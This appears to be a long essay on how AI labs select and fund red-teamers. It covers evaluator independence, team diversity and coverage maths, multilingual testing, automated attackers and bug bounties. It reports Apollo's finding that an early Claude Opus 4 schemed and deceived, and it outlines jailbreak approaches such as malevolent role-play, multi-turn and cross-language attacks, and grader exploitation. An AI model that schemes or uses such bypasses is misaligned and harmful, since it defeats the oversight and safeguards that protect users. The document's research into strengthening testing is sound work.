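Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. Some audit firms worked under both systems simultaneously and reported more truthfully under the new one, which makes it hard to blame the false reports on a few bad firms. Plants responded by cutting their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely plants differ), a modest but real improvement.

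The experiment tested the changes together, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. For instance, random assignment might have achieved little without the repeat measurements. This limits how far the experiment supports having a central body assign AI testers.

AI testing resembles the Gujarat audits in that labs usually choose their outside testers and often pay them. The comparison is much weaker in other respects. A second inspector can measure a plant's true emissions, and the legal limit gave auditors an obvious number to keep their readings under. When an AI red-teamer reports that a model gave worrying advice on one occasion, two honest experts can disagree about how worrying it was. A benchmark score is easier to check by repeating the measurement, as in Gujarat, provided the checker can get the same version of the model.

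A polluting plant wanted a certificate and had little use for accurate results, whereas a lab often wants to hear about a flaw before launch, because it will be blamed if a user finds it afterwards. Its testers therefore have less reason to hide a jailbreak from it than to soften a public judgement that the model is unsafe to release. If dependence biases AI testing, the bias is probably worse in published conclusions than in private bug reports.

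Concern for its reputation can make an evaluator either stricter or more lenient. The market in Gujarat had many auditors, who could compete by being lenient. Few organisations can evaluate the most advanced models, so a lab would find METR hard to replace, and METR would lose much of its value if people stopped believing it. But there are also few labs, and an evaluator that loses access to one loses a large part of its work.

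### Close testers who still criticise

Several evaluators with close ties to labs have published findings that a tester afraid of displeasing the lab would have left out. In 2025 Apollo Research advised Anthropic against releasing an early version of Claude Opus 4, even for use inside the company, because the model schemed and deceived so often. Anthropic published this advice in its system card and released a later version.

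METR has been especially willing to criticise Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) published two versions of a review of the company's February report on the risk from automated AI research. METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion and expected Anthropic to revise the public text in response.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues at length that the company's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, which means pursuing aims that their developers did not intend. One of its eight main claims is that severe, pervasive and unnoticed misalignment is "very unlikely".

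Jurkovic and colleagues agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to pose a high risk, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or training had made them safe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Their main reason for thinking the risk is low will weaken as models improve.

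Confidential material made METR's review more critical. The reviewers read an internal version of the report with examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. These examples led them to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers learned of this conclusion but could not see the examples or judge whether they were typical. The review was also limited, since the reviewers relied only on the internal report and described their work as relatively lightweight.

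When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it received a version with five passages that Anthropic removed from the public text. In a 2025 pilot, METR (2025) read both the redacted and unredacted drafts, then asked for and received more evidence, in writing and in conversation.

METR had far more access in the November study, but readers had to take more on trust. Bot Mutiny reports that over eleven weeks at Anthropic, METR's evaluators did the work of roughly two and a half full-time employees and conducted about 15 interviews. They took no payment, but Anthropic gave them free use of its models. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

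Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help rival developers move faster. METR published a list of what it could and could not discuss. The missing items included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what was holding research back, so outsiders cannot properly check the central estimate. Anthropic's reason is plausible, because competitors would want those details.

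Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, before METR had reached a conclusion. METR disclosed the change and acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. A tester that only wanted to be invited back would probably have left out the second finding.

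In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) objects to any reliance on opaque judgement. She argues that the science of how humans might lose control of AI is too young for evaluators to work like accountants auditing a balance sheet, and that nobody can develop safety standards from verdicts based on secret evidence. If she is right, making METR perfectly independent would solve only part of the problem, because other researchers still could not test its reasoning.

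METR's record is good evidence that closeness to a lab does not always silence a tester, but it is less clear that closeness has no effect. In October and November, METR criticised Anthropic's arguments but accepted its main conclusion that the risk was low. That conclusion may well be correct, but a slightly too friendly evaluator might have written much the same thing. No second team had the same access to check the findings, as the researchers' inspectors did in Gujarat.

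Direct evidence of bias among AI red-teamers is thin. Nobody seems to have randomly assigned some testers to depend on a lab and compared their findings with those of independent testers. Researchers could run such an experiment on a public model without much difficulty by giving two groups of evaluators the same task, telling only one group that the lab would choose whom to hire again, and seeing which group reported more serious flaws. For now, readers of the biosecurity specialist's report should want to know who approved it and whether she hopes to work for the lab again, but they cannot calculate how much to discount it.

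## When a more varied team finds more flaws

A red team misses a flaw only when every member misses it. A lab with one seat left should therefore ask what a candidate would find that the rest of the team would miss, which can be very different from how much she would find alone.

### How coverage adds up

Coverage is the share of a system's flaws that at least one member of a team finds. Suppose that tester *i* finds a certain flaw with probability *p*ᵢ, and that the testers search independently. The chance that a team of *n* misses the flaw is the product of each member's chance of missing it:

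(1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂) × … × (1 − *p*ₙ)

Suppose a model has 100 flaws (all numbers in this example are invented). Eighty are familiar, such as variations on known jailbreaks, and 20 are of a kind few people in the field think about. A specialist has a 50% chance of finding each familiar flaw and a 5% chance of finding each unfamiliar one. Someone from outside the field has a 10% chance of finding each familiar flaw and a 50% chance of finding each unfamiliar one.

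The specialist working alone finds 41 flaws on average, and the outsider finds 18. A lab that ranked applicants by individual score would fill all ten seats with specialists. The table shows what different teams of ten would find.

| Team | Familiar flaws found (of 80) | Unfamiliar flaws found (of 20) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 specialists | 79.9 | 8.0 | 88 |
| 9 specialists, 1 outsider | 79.9 | 13.7 | 94 |
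| 8 specialists, 2 outsiders | 79.7 | 16.7 | 96 |
| 6 specialists, 4 outsiders | 79.2 | 19.1 | 98 |
| 10 outsiders | 52.1 | 20.0 | 72 |

If each specialist has a 50% chance of finding a familiar flaw, ten specialists all miss it only about once in a thousand times (0.5¹⁰), so the tenth has almost nothing left to find. Replacing the tenth specialist with an outsider loses less than 0.1 familiar flaws on average and gains nearly six unfamiliar ones, but a team made up entirely of outsiders finds the fewest flaws.

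The formula overestimates how many flaws the specialists find because it treats their searches as independent. People who trained together and use the same tools tend to miss the same things. In the extreme case, ten specialists who think exactly alike find only the 41 flaws that one of them would find alone. If two independent outsiders replace two of these identical specialists, the total rises to about 63. That is a gain of 22 flaws, compared with 8 when the specialists search independently, so outsiders add most to a team whose members are alike.

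The gain can also shrink or disappear. If only 2 of the 100 flaws are unfamiliar, swapping in two outsiders adds less than one flaw to the number found. If the outsiders are no better than the specialists at finding unfamiliar flaws, the mixed team does very slightly worse, because a different background helps only when it comes with some skill at finding flaws.

Small teams are another exception. Two specialists find about 62 flaws, while a specialist and an outsider find about 54, because two people still leave many familiar flaws to be found. With a team of three, the two options are about equal. A lab choosing only two outside testers should probably pick the two best, while a lab adding a tenth should probably look for someone different from the other nine.

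Lab staff also have to understand what the outsiders report. The sociologist might notice that a chatbot's polite advice would lead a clinic's receptionist to send the wrong patients home, while an engineer reading the same transcript might see a normal answer. If staff recognise only one in four of the outsiders' unfamiliar findings as flaws, the gain from two outsiders falls from more than eight flaws to fewer than two.

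The reasoning above assumes that all flaws are equally important. A lab that fears one catastrophic flaw of a familiar kind may reasonably prefer a tenth specialist in that kind, even though she adds very little to the number of flaws found.

### Hong and Page's theorem

Many arguments for varied teams rest on a stronger claim, that a diverse group can beat a group of the best individuals. Hong and Page (2004) support this claim with a computer simulation and a theorem in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*.

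In the simulation, 2,000 points lie on a circle, each with a random value between 0 and 100, and the aim is to reach a point with a high value. Each problem solver, or agent, has a list of three step lengths, such as 1, 4 and 11. It checks the points that many places ahead, moves whenever it finds a higher value, and stops when none of its steps leads to one. In a group, each agent continues from where the last one stopped, and the search ends when no agent can find a higher value.

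When Hong and Page allowed step lengths of up to 12, ten randomly chosen agents reached an average value of 94.53, against 92.56 for the ten agents with the best individual scores. The best agents tended to use the same step lengths, so they got stuck in the same places. When Hong and Page doubled the groups to 20, the random group still did better, but by less than one point.

The theorem is more abstract. It makes four main assumptions:

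- An agent never makes a solution worse.
- No agent finds the best solution from every starting point.
- Wherever one agent gets stuck short of the best solution, some other agent in the population can improve on it.
- One agent is better on average than all the others.

Hong and Page prove that, under these conditions and for some group sizes, a randomly drawn group outperforms an equally large group of the best individuals from a larger random sample.

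In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson objected that the theorem was wrong as stated and trivial once corrected. It needs the further assumption that no two solutions have the same value, and it depends on unlimited copies of each agent. In Thompson's example, a population has six kinds of agent, which together always reach the best solution. Fifty random draws will almost certainly include all six kinds. But if someone draws 10,000 agents and keeps the best fifty, these will almost certainly all be copies of the single best agent, and together they achieve no more than one copy does. This choice does not arise in hiring people, because job applicants are not identical copies of one another.

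Thompson also reran the simulation and got the same result, but disputed the explanation. Groups chosen to be as diverse as possible, by Hong and Page's measure, did worse than the typical random group. She concluded that the random group succeeded because of randomness, which often improves algorithms, and not because of diversity.

The College Fix's *Mathematicians refute oft-cited ‘diversity trumps ability’ study* printed Page's reply in full. He treated the missing assumption as a technicality, because two random values have no chance of being exactly equal. He agreed that the theorem's conditions were strong and that ability could also beat diversity, and said a group's potential depends on both. This is more modest than his position in his 2007 book, where he called the claim as true as 1 + 1 = 2.

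The most useful reply for anyone choosing a team is *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (Grim, Singer and colleagues, 2019). They ran the simulation on 1,000 random landscapes, and the random group won 97.6% of the time. Groups built to cover as many different step lengths as possible clearly beat the random groups, which counts against Thompson's explanation. The variety of step lengths helped, but Hong and Page's measure of diversity had captured it badly.

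But Grim and colleagues also found that the "best" agents in the original simulation were just lucky. Because the values were random, an agent that did well on one landscape did no better than average on the next. Real experts' skill carries over to new problems. When Grim and colleagues made neighbouring points more alike, the agents' skill did carry over, and groups of the best agents began to win, though only by small margins. Variety won again when agents had a much wider range of step lengths. With smaller groups, the best individuals had the advantage, as in the coverage example.

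Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, lists ten assumptions the theorem needs, then removes the copies of problem solvers and proves an opposite theorem in which ability beats diversity. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* replicates the models and concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models give no reliable evidence of when.

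A lab shouldn't choose its testers based on this theorem, which is about people searching in turn for a single best answer. A lab keeps every flaw that any red-teamer reports, so the coverage formula describes red-teaming better. The debate does raise the question of how well skill carries over to new tasks. Someone who has broken five models with the same general method will probably do well on a sixth, which is a reason to choose proven attackers for stress-testing safeguards. Past success is a weaker guide to who will discover a new kind of risk.

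Hong and Page also limited their claim to what they call functional diversity, meaning differences in how people represent problems and try to solve them. They warned that groups whose members have different identities often have more conflict and less trust. These problems may matter less for red-teamers who work separately and send in their own reports.

### Three hundred crowdworkers

Evidence from real red teams is less clear-cut. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), 324 crowdworkers in the United States made 38,961 attempts to get Anthropic's early language models to say harmful things. Those models were far weaker than today's, so the success rates are out of date, but how the crowdworkers behaved is still informative.

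About 50 of the workers made roughly 80% of the attacks, so for many purposes the team was effectively about 50 people. Some workers were also much better than others at getting harmful answers. Anthropic paid most of them for each set of five conversations, which rewarded speed, and some reused a template that asked for an insulting word for one group after another.

Even this large crowd missed some kinds of attack. Ganguli and colleagues saw no attacks that asked for harmful code, although the models had trained partly on code. Anthropic's own staff, testing informally, found they could get harmful answers by asking the model to play a malevolent character, an attack that did not appear in the data from hundreds of outsiders. The staff knew the model well and had no reason to hurry, so the example supports variety of method and experience, but it also shows that insiders can sometimes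 supply that variety.

Ganguli and colleagues could not test whether workers' backgrounds affected what they found, because they collected the data anonymously. Only 115 workers filled in the demographic survey. The team also could not tell whether some attacks had worked. When a model gave instructions for making a bomb or a drug, the team did not know whether the worker could judge the answer.

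People also disagreed about what counted as success. Attackers had rated their own attacks, and three reviewers each rated a sample of 1,000 of them. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance, agreement among the four ratings was 0.32, or 0.49 when the ratings were reduced to yes or no. The number of flaws a team is judged to have found therefore depends partly on who reads the transcripts.

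### Matching testers to the harm

Google DeepMind tested whether a person's background makes a difference in attacking and, separately, in judging. For *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) recruited 225 red-teamers, who held 8,360 conversations with one of the company's models. A program assigned each person a rule to break, how hard to push, a type of use and sometimes a demographic group to target. Half of the attacks on a group were meant to come from its members and half from other people.

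Members were no better at attacking than non-members. They got the model to break the rule they were targeting in 26% of attempts, compared with 29% for non-members, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Weidinger and colleagues had expected members to know the relevant stereotypes better. Perhaps they did, but most adults also know the common stereotypes about other groups, and the instructions told everyone what to target.

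Background mattered more when people judged the results. Members of the targeted group thought the model had broken the hate-speech rule in 50% of conversations, compared with 41% for non-members. For stereotypes the figures were 44% and 41%, a difference that could be due to chance. Members more often objected to indirect references and "positive" stereotypes, while non-members more often objected when the model failed to challenge something offensive the user had said.

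No independent measure of hate speech exists to check either group against, so the group that flags more is not necessarily more accurate. Weidinger and colleagues argue that the people a remark is about have the better claim to judge it. Even someone who disagrees can accept that a panel with no members of that group would have reported fewer problems, and that the lab would not have known.

When two judges' ratings differed widely, a third judge read the conversation and both explanations before giving a rating. Weidinger and colleagues kept all three ratings instead of taking a majority vote, in which the view of a small group would usually lose.

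This result suggests that labs could get some of the benefit of variety by having a more varied group read the transcripts, without adding attackers. But all the participants lived in the United States and worked in English, so the study can't show what people from other countries would have noticed.

### Testing in other languages

The largest exercise on this question began in Singapore in November 2024, when the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) brought together experts in language, culture and AI from nine Asian countries. They tested four models, including since-replaced versions of Claude and Llama, for stereotypes about social groups in their own countries. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge*, the experts produced more than 1,000 successful prompts, and members of the public joined online the next month. Singapore AISI's *IMDA’s AI Safety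 Red Teaming Challenge* (2025) puts the total at over 350 participants.

Campaign Asia's *Nearly 70% of bias incidents in AI LLMs occur in regional languages* also reports that 86.1% of the incidents took only a single prompt. The testers mostly needed to ask ordinary questions in the right language and recognise a stereotype in the answer, rather than devise clever attacks.

The 70% figure is the share of incidents that came from prompts in regional languages. If testers also wrote 70% of their prompts in those languages, the prompts were no more likely to produce an incident than English ones. According to the University of Tokyo (2024), which sent a team, the November event had a two-hour round in English only, followed by a two-hour round in English and the testers' native languages. Regional languages therefore took up at most half of the time. If the 70% came from that event alone,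 testers found incidents at least 2.3 times as fast in their own languages as in English. But the figure may include the online phase, and the two hours of practice testers had before the second round could explain some of the difference.

*Global Index on Responsible AI (2026)* also describes safety guardrails as weaker in the regional languages than in English. The challenge had no comparison group, such as American testers using English, so it can't show how much the testers' cultural knowledge contributed beyond their language skills. But a team with no Thai speakers will clearly miss flaws that appear only in Thai.

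*Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages (2026)* cites an experiment by Singhania and colleagues in which models became about 71% more vulnerable after five turns of conversation in English, and up to 195% more vulnerable when attackers combined long conversations with other languages. It also says that red-teamers who speak Yoruba or Nigerian Pidgin are especially scarce and that the standard red-teaming benchmarks are only in English. *SEA-SafeguardBench (2025)*, a set of safety tests for South-East Asia, found that models still struggled with risks that depend on local culture.

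The problem extends beyond stereotypes. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes a second challenge, in which more than 80 people from 14 Asian countries tried to make AI applications leak data. Officials told GovInsider, for its article *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk*, that guardrails that look robust in English can fail when users switch to another language, script or regional slang.

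Public exercises like these are one way to find such testers. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You (2025)* argues that these exercises can recruit from a whole country or region, with all its variety, and so find people who know the local norms. For an unreleased model, a lab would still have to vet a Khmer-speaking tester in the week or two before launch.

### Which differences matter

The evidence that diversity helps red teams find more flaws is strongest for language, followed by culture and personal experience. The last two help mainly by changing what people recognise as harmful.

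There is a strong practical case for including domain experts, because someone has to judge whether a model's bomb-making instructions would work. Yet many red-teamers seem to work without them. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice (2026)* reports interviews with 22 people who red-team language models. None had worked with experts from outside computer science on this task, although several thought it would help. The interviewees may not be typical of the largest labs, which do hire biologists and chemists.

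Variety of method also seems to help, since Anthropic's staff found attacks that the crowd missed. Labs can produce some of this variety by giving testers different instructions. Weidinger and colleagues assigned topics to their testers, then compared the conversations with those from two exercises with looser instructions, one run by Ganguli and colleagues and the other held at the DEF CON hacker conference in 2023. The testers with assigned topics covered at least as wide a range of subjects. In the looser exercises, the crowdworkers concentrated on crime and malicious requests, and many of the hackers on passwords and personal data. However, someone has to think of the topics first, and experts may do worse if rigid instructions stop them following a hunch.

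Differences in threat assumptions, meaning what people think could go wrong, are harder to study. The best clue comes from a fourth set of conversations in the same comparison, which ordinary users had flagged because the model behaved badly. About 30% of these fell into a group concerned with advice and recommendations, the users' most common complaint. Fewer than 1% of the red-teamers' conversations across all three exercises fell into that group.

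Some of those complaints were probably about unhelpful answers rather than safety, and the conversations came from different models, so the gap doesn't precisely measure what red teams miss. It is still the best evidence here for including the sociologist on the team, because three quite different groups of red-teamers hardly looked at advice.

There is the least evidence about political diversity. Neither Ganguli and colleagues nor Weidinger and colleagues compared testers by their politics. One disagreement among the DeepMind judges shows why it could matter. A user had asked the model for controversial women, and every woman it named was conservative. One judge saw bias, another did not, and the third decided it was probably a coincidence. A panel with different politics might well have decided otherwise.

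### Can automated attackers supply the variety?

Labs increasingly use language models to attack other language models. An automated attacker needs no background check and can make thousands of attempts. If each independent attempt has a 0.1% chance of finding a flaw, the attacker will almost certainly find it within 10,000 attempts. But more attempts don't help if the attacker never tries the kind of attack that would expose the flaw.

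*GPT-Red (2026)* describes an automated attacker, trained against other models, that had a much higher average success rate than human red-teamers. Its attacks also varied a lot, even within the same task. The paper adds that people may still find new scenarios or classes of attack that the system misses. An average success rate can't show whether they do, because it measures how often an attacker achieves goals someone has already set.

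Automated methods also differ greatly in how varied their attacks are. *OpenRT (2026)* scored many of them for variety, and the scores ranged from almost zero to 0.82. More varied methods were not reliably more successful, since some repetitive ones broke models very often and some inventive ones usually failed. A lab that picks its automated attacker by success rate alone may therefore choose one that repeats the same kind of attack.

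Designers of automated attackers can reward variety directly, but they then have to define it. According to *AutoPI (2026)*, most earlier automated attackers for one common type of attack aimed at success and efficiency and left variety to chance. Some other systems use a grid of harms and attack styles, and look for an attack that fits each combination. People draw up the grid, so it leaves out any harm they forgot. Others reward attacks that differ in wording, but *AutoPI* cites a finding that attackers tend to earn such rewards without producing much variety.

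Another approach is to have the attacker imitate different people. *PersonaTeaming (2025)* gave an automated system personas such as a political strategist and a stay-at-home mother. The personas made the attacks more varied and often more successful, although personas of ordinary users, used alone, lowered the success rate. According to the paper, the personas remain far from real expertise and lived experience and can be stereotypical. A model playing a sociologist will mostly raise the concerns that its training data associate with sociologists, so it may miss something that a real sociologist recently noticed in a clinic but nobody has written about.

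*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model (2026)* says its system was not specifically trained or tested to attack in languages other than English, which is a further limit. The paper also relied on automatic judges, because recognising some of the unfamiliar harms would have taken specialised expertise. An automatic judge can therefore discard an important finding from an automated attacker.

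So far, automation seems to add a lot of variety in wording and technique, but much less in ideas about what could go wrong. Weidinger and colleagues suggest that automated tools could explore the many possible prompts while people define the risks and deal with unclear cases. For example, the sociologist could describe a receptionist who asks a chatbot which patients can wait until Monday. An automated attacker could try thousands of versions of that question overnight, and the sociologist could spend his week reading the answers that looked odd.

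## What bug bounties show about invited and open testing

Software companies began paying strangers to find flaws long before AI labs did, so they have a longer record of what happens when many different people help look. *On the Benefits of Bug Bounty Programs* (2021) names Netscape, an early web browser company, as a forerunner in 1995 and says the benefits are still hard to quantify.

### How a bounty works

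An organisation running a bug bounty starts by publishing a scope, which lists the systems people may attack, and rules about how they may attack them. A hacker who finds a flaw sends in a report explaining how to reproduce it. Someone then triages the report by checking whether the flaw is real, in scope and not already reported, and how serious it is. The organisation pays for reports that pass, usually more for worse flaws and usually only to the first person to report each one. Once it has fixed the flaw, it may let the finder publish the details.

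Anyone who accepts the rules can join a public bounty. In a private one, the organisation chooses whom to invite, often from people who have done well before, and usually asks them to keep everything confidential. Bugcrowd, which runs bounties for other organisations, once counted more than 600 programmes and found that 77% were private.

### Hack the Pentagon

In April 2016 the US Department of Defense invited hackers to attack five of its public websites in the federal government's first bug bounty. HackerOne, a bounty company, helped recruit 1,410 people. According to the department's *"Hack the Pentagon" Fact Sheet* (2016), the first report arrived after 13 minutes. By the time the programme closed in May, participants had sent 1,189 reports, of which 138 described valid flaws that nobody else had reported.

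Participants didn't need an invitation, but they had to have the right to work in the United States and could not live in a country under US trade sanctions, Digital Trends reported, and most serving members of the military could not take part. Only people who had sent in a qualifying report then faced a criminal background check. They could refuse the check if they gave up the money, according to Route Fifty's *Registration opens for DOD bug-bounty program* (2016). FCW (2016) reported that 252 people submitted at least one flaw and 117 received payment, so the department may have needed to check only about 120 people instead of 1,410.

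HackerOne hired a private firm to do the checks. The US Digital Service (USDS), a government technology team that helped run the programme, thought this arrangement also reassured hackers who feared the department wanted to build a database of them. A lab that red-teamers distrust in the same way could use the same arrangement.

The department could let people test first and check them afterwards because the websites were already public, so a hostile hacker could have attacked them without registering. The department kept its critical systems out of the programme. A lab could not use the same order with an unreleased model, because a tester who failed the background check would already have seen the model.

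The whole programme cost $150,000, or less than $1,100 per flaw, and about half the money went to the hackers. USDS's *Identifying Security Vulnerabilities in Department of Defense Websites* gives the department's own estimate that a comparable audit by an outside firm would have cost more than $1 million. However, the $150,000 presumably leaves out the staff who stood by to fix each flaw as it came in. The fact that earlier professional tests had missed all 138 flaws is more convincing than the cost comparison.

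For sensitive systems, the department used a restricted programme run by Synack, a security company that vets its hackers. In January 2017, 80 vetted researchers spent more than 2,500 hours, or about 31 hours each, attacking an internal system that moves files between sensitive networks. They found "a number of extremely critical issues", according to USDS's *Hack the Pentagon* (2017). A few weeks earlier, 371 people had registered for a bounty on the Army's recruiting websites and found 118 new flaws. USDS gives no count for the Synack group, so the two programmes can't be compared by number of flaws.

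The Department of Defense expanded the scheme in 2018 with $34 million in contracts for three companies, Defense Daily reported. The new contracts let vetted hackers imitate insiders as well as outside attackers, according to FedTech (2018). The department says its bounty researchers have passed "extensive background screening" and can come from NATO and Five Eyes intelligence alliance countries as well as the United States.

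Despite this screening, the Department of Defense says that bounty researchers typically have more diverse and less standard backgrounds than its own red teams. It gives no figures and was promoting the programme at the time, but the claim is plausible, since almost any group of outside hackers will be more varied than a team of defence employees. USDS's *Hacking the Pentagon* reports that one of the highest earners in the early programmes was a 17-year-old who submitted 30 flaws in Air Force systems. A lab that asks applicants for an affiliation and a track record might well have rejected this person.

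### New people or more work from the same people

In *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016) studied rewards paid by 35 public HackerOne programmes. They found that the number of flaws discovered grows slightly faster than the number of researchers in a programme (*h*). It is roughly proportional to *h*^1.10, so doubling the researchers goes with about 2.1 times as many flaws.

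Individual researchers get diminishing returns within a single programme. The chance that a researcher reaches a *k*th flaw falls as *k*^−1.85, while the total reward for *k* flaws rises as *k*^1.40. The expected payoff is the product of the two, so it falls as *k*^−0.45 and is about 27% lower at the tenth flaw than at the fifth. Across all programmes together, the expected payoff rises slightly with each flaw, so researchers do better by moving to a new programme than by staying.

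Maillart and colleagues think this happens because each person has particular skills and ways of thinking, and stops finding bugs after finding those they are suited to find. They advise organisations to focus on recruiting people who are new to a programme rather than on keeping those who have already done well. They also criticise Uber for using its bounty to pick a permanent group of experts to hire, because people who don't expect a job may lose interest. Labs that value long relationships with their testers are doing something similar to Uber, though a newcomer may have only a week to learn an unreleased model, compared with months to learn the system in a bounty.

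There are reasons to be cautious about these results. The data record rewards, so they seem to count only people who found at least one flaw, and it is not surprising that more such people found more flaws. A big, popular product may also attract more researchers and contain more flaws, without one causing the other. Maillart and colleagues did not measure researchers' skills or ways of thinking, and the data might look much the same if researchers found the easy flaws first and then got bored.

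Dice's *Bug Bounties* reports an opposing argument from MIT, that most participants lack the skill to find serious flaws and a few elite hackers find nearly all of them. The two positions are closer than they sound, because Maillart and colleagues' data also have a long tail, in which a few people find a great many flaws. If the pattern in that tail held for everyone, the top fifth of finders would account for about 54% of the flaws. An organisation can strongly want those people and still need a steady supply of newcomers, because it can't reliably predict which newcomers will find many flaws.

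### An invited round and a public one

The closest thing in AI to a direct comparison of invited and open testing comes from Anthropic's tests of Constitutional Classifiers, a defence that screens a model's inputs and outputs and blocks anything it classifies as dangerous. Anthropic had an invited group attack one version, then let the public attack another.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the invited round. About 800 people applied. An older Anthropic model, Claude 3 Opus, scored their written answers from 1 to 5 for effort, skill and ethics, and Anthropic invited 405 people, nearly all from the highest scorers. The invitees included professors, experienced red-teamers and keen beginners. This screening was quick and probably more open than inviting acquaintances, but the ethics score may mostly measure whether applicants know what to write.

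The top prize of $15,000 was for a universal jailbreak that got detailed answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but no participant found one.

The public round ran for a week in February 2025 and had eight questions, all about chemical weapons. It offered no prize at first, and TechRadar's *Anthropic has a new security system it says can stop almost all* quotes a critic who accused Anthropic of getting the community to do its work for free. The company added prizes after two days. Nobody got past all eight questions in the first five days, but four entrants did after that. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that one of them, a team of two, had a universal jailbreak.

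| | Invited round | Public round |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Two months | One week |
| Participants | 183 active, out of 405 invited | 339 |
| Estimated effort | 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417) | 3,700 hours |
| Forbidden questions | 10 | 8 |
| Universal jailbreaks | 0 | 1, plus a borderline case |
| Money paid | $95,000 | $55,000 |

The participant numbers are not quite comparable. Anthropic counted invited people as active if they had sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers had blocked them at least three times. The public figure of 339 is the number of people who passed the first question, so it probably leaves out those who tried and failed.

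The two groups attacked different systems, so the results don't show that an open crowd found what a selected group could not. The invited group attacked a prototype that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it hard to break but useless as a product. The public group presumably attacked something close to the improved version that Anthropic had just described, which refused only 0.38 percentage points more traffic than a model without the classifiers. Public participants also learned immediately from an automatic grader whether an answer counted, while invited participants could resubmit each report only once.

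Chance could also explain the difference, and a single success is too little evidence to rank the two groups. The public found one universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours. If the invited group had found them at the same rate on an equally difficult system, it would have had about a 28% chance of finding none in its 4,720 hours (e^(−4,720/3,700)).

The public round shows that opening a test to the public can be worthwhile even after a lab has done a lot of testing. The improved classifiers had blocked more than 95% of attacks in automated tests, but public testers still found a universal jailbreak within a week. Opening the test added little security risk, because the model behind the classifiers was already on sale.

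One result from Anthropic's later bounties favours the specialists. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of several newer systems, with top prizes of up to $35,000. Bounty participants made about 569,000 attempts against one system and found five serious flaws but no universal jailbreak. Expert red-teamers outside the bounty then found universal jailbreaks for the same system, using automated tools and a lot of effort. If Anthropic had relied on the bounty alone, it would have thought the system safer than it was.

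The final system did better. In about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours, participants found one serious flaw and no universal jailbreak. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because the outside experts had beaten an earlier system after its bounty also turned up no universal jailbreak.

### OpenAI's biology bounties

OpenAI's bounties for universal jailbreaks in biology have all been private. In the first round, OpenAI (2025) offered $25,000 for one prompt that would make the model answer ten forbidden questions. It repeated the offer for GPT-5 that September, after releasing the model. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025), the company invited people from "a vetted list of trusted bio red-teamers" and also took applications, which asked for a name, an affiliation, a short track record and a 150-word plan.

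The April 2026 round for GPT-5.5 had only five questions and the same top prize (OpenAI, *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, 2026). In July, OpenAI (2026) turned the bounty into a permanent private programme, starting with GPT-5.6, and doubled the reward to $50,000. People can now apply at any time.

Getting in seems fairly easy on paper, but the confidentiality terms are strict. In the GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 rounds, the non-disclosure agreement covered every prompt, answer, finding and message. This combination makes some sense for a model that anyone can use, because a hostile applicant gains little from being admitted, while a working jailbreak for biology is a serious information hazard. But the confidentiality terms also mean that the public learns very little. OpenAI did not say in its July announcement whether anybody had won an earlier round, and participants who know have agreed not to disclose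 it.

A prize for the first success also affects who applies. If 100 equally good people enter and there is a 50% chance that one of them wins $25,000, each can expect $125 on average, plus perhaps a smaller award for partial success. Someone with a salary and an interest in the problem can afford to spend a week on those terms, but a freelancer who needs to pay rent might not be able to. The prize therefore tends to attract people who have jobs or money, or who are unusually confident, even if OpenAI treats every application fairly.

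### Open contests

The 2023 exercise at DEF CON was far more open. More than 2,000 people took turns of about 50 minutes at laptops, trying to earn points by getting models from eight companies to misbehave. Many had never attacked a language model before, so the event brought in more new people than any vetted programme has, but each turn was too short to develop an unusual idea.

Gray Swan, an AI security company, runs online contests that last for weeks. In one that began in March 2025, participants made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 AI agents to break their rules, and more than 60,000 succeeded. In such numbers, even the least successful approach can be useful to a lab, which can train its defences on the attempts. However, the organisers chose the rules and scenarios beforehand, so these figures measure how well people attack those targets and can't show how many important targets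 the organisers left out.

Bounties and contests like these have mostly tested models that were already public, or models behind the safeguards that users would face. A lab is unlikely to give a helpful-only model to 2,000 strangers, however valuable adding people may be under the coverage formula. Labs could hold an open contest on a safeguarded model shortly before its launch, but this would show competitors what the model can do.

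### What a bounty pays for

Participants in a bounty work towards the rule that decides who gets paid. In Anthropic's invited round, an automatic grader compared each answer with a list of points that a model without safeguards would have made. Sharma and colleagues found that the most successful reports often got good marks for answers that contained the right technical terms but would have been little practical use to an attacker. They concluded that participants had mainly exploited the grading rather than broken the defence.

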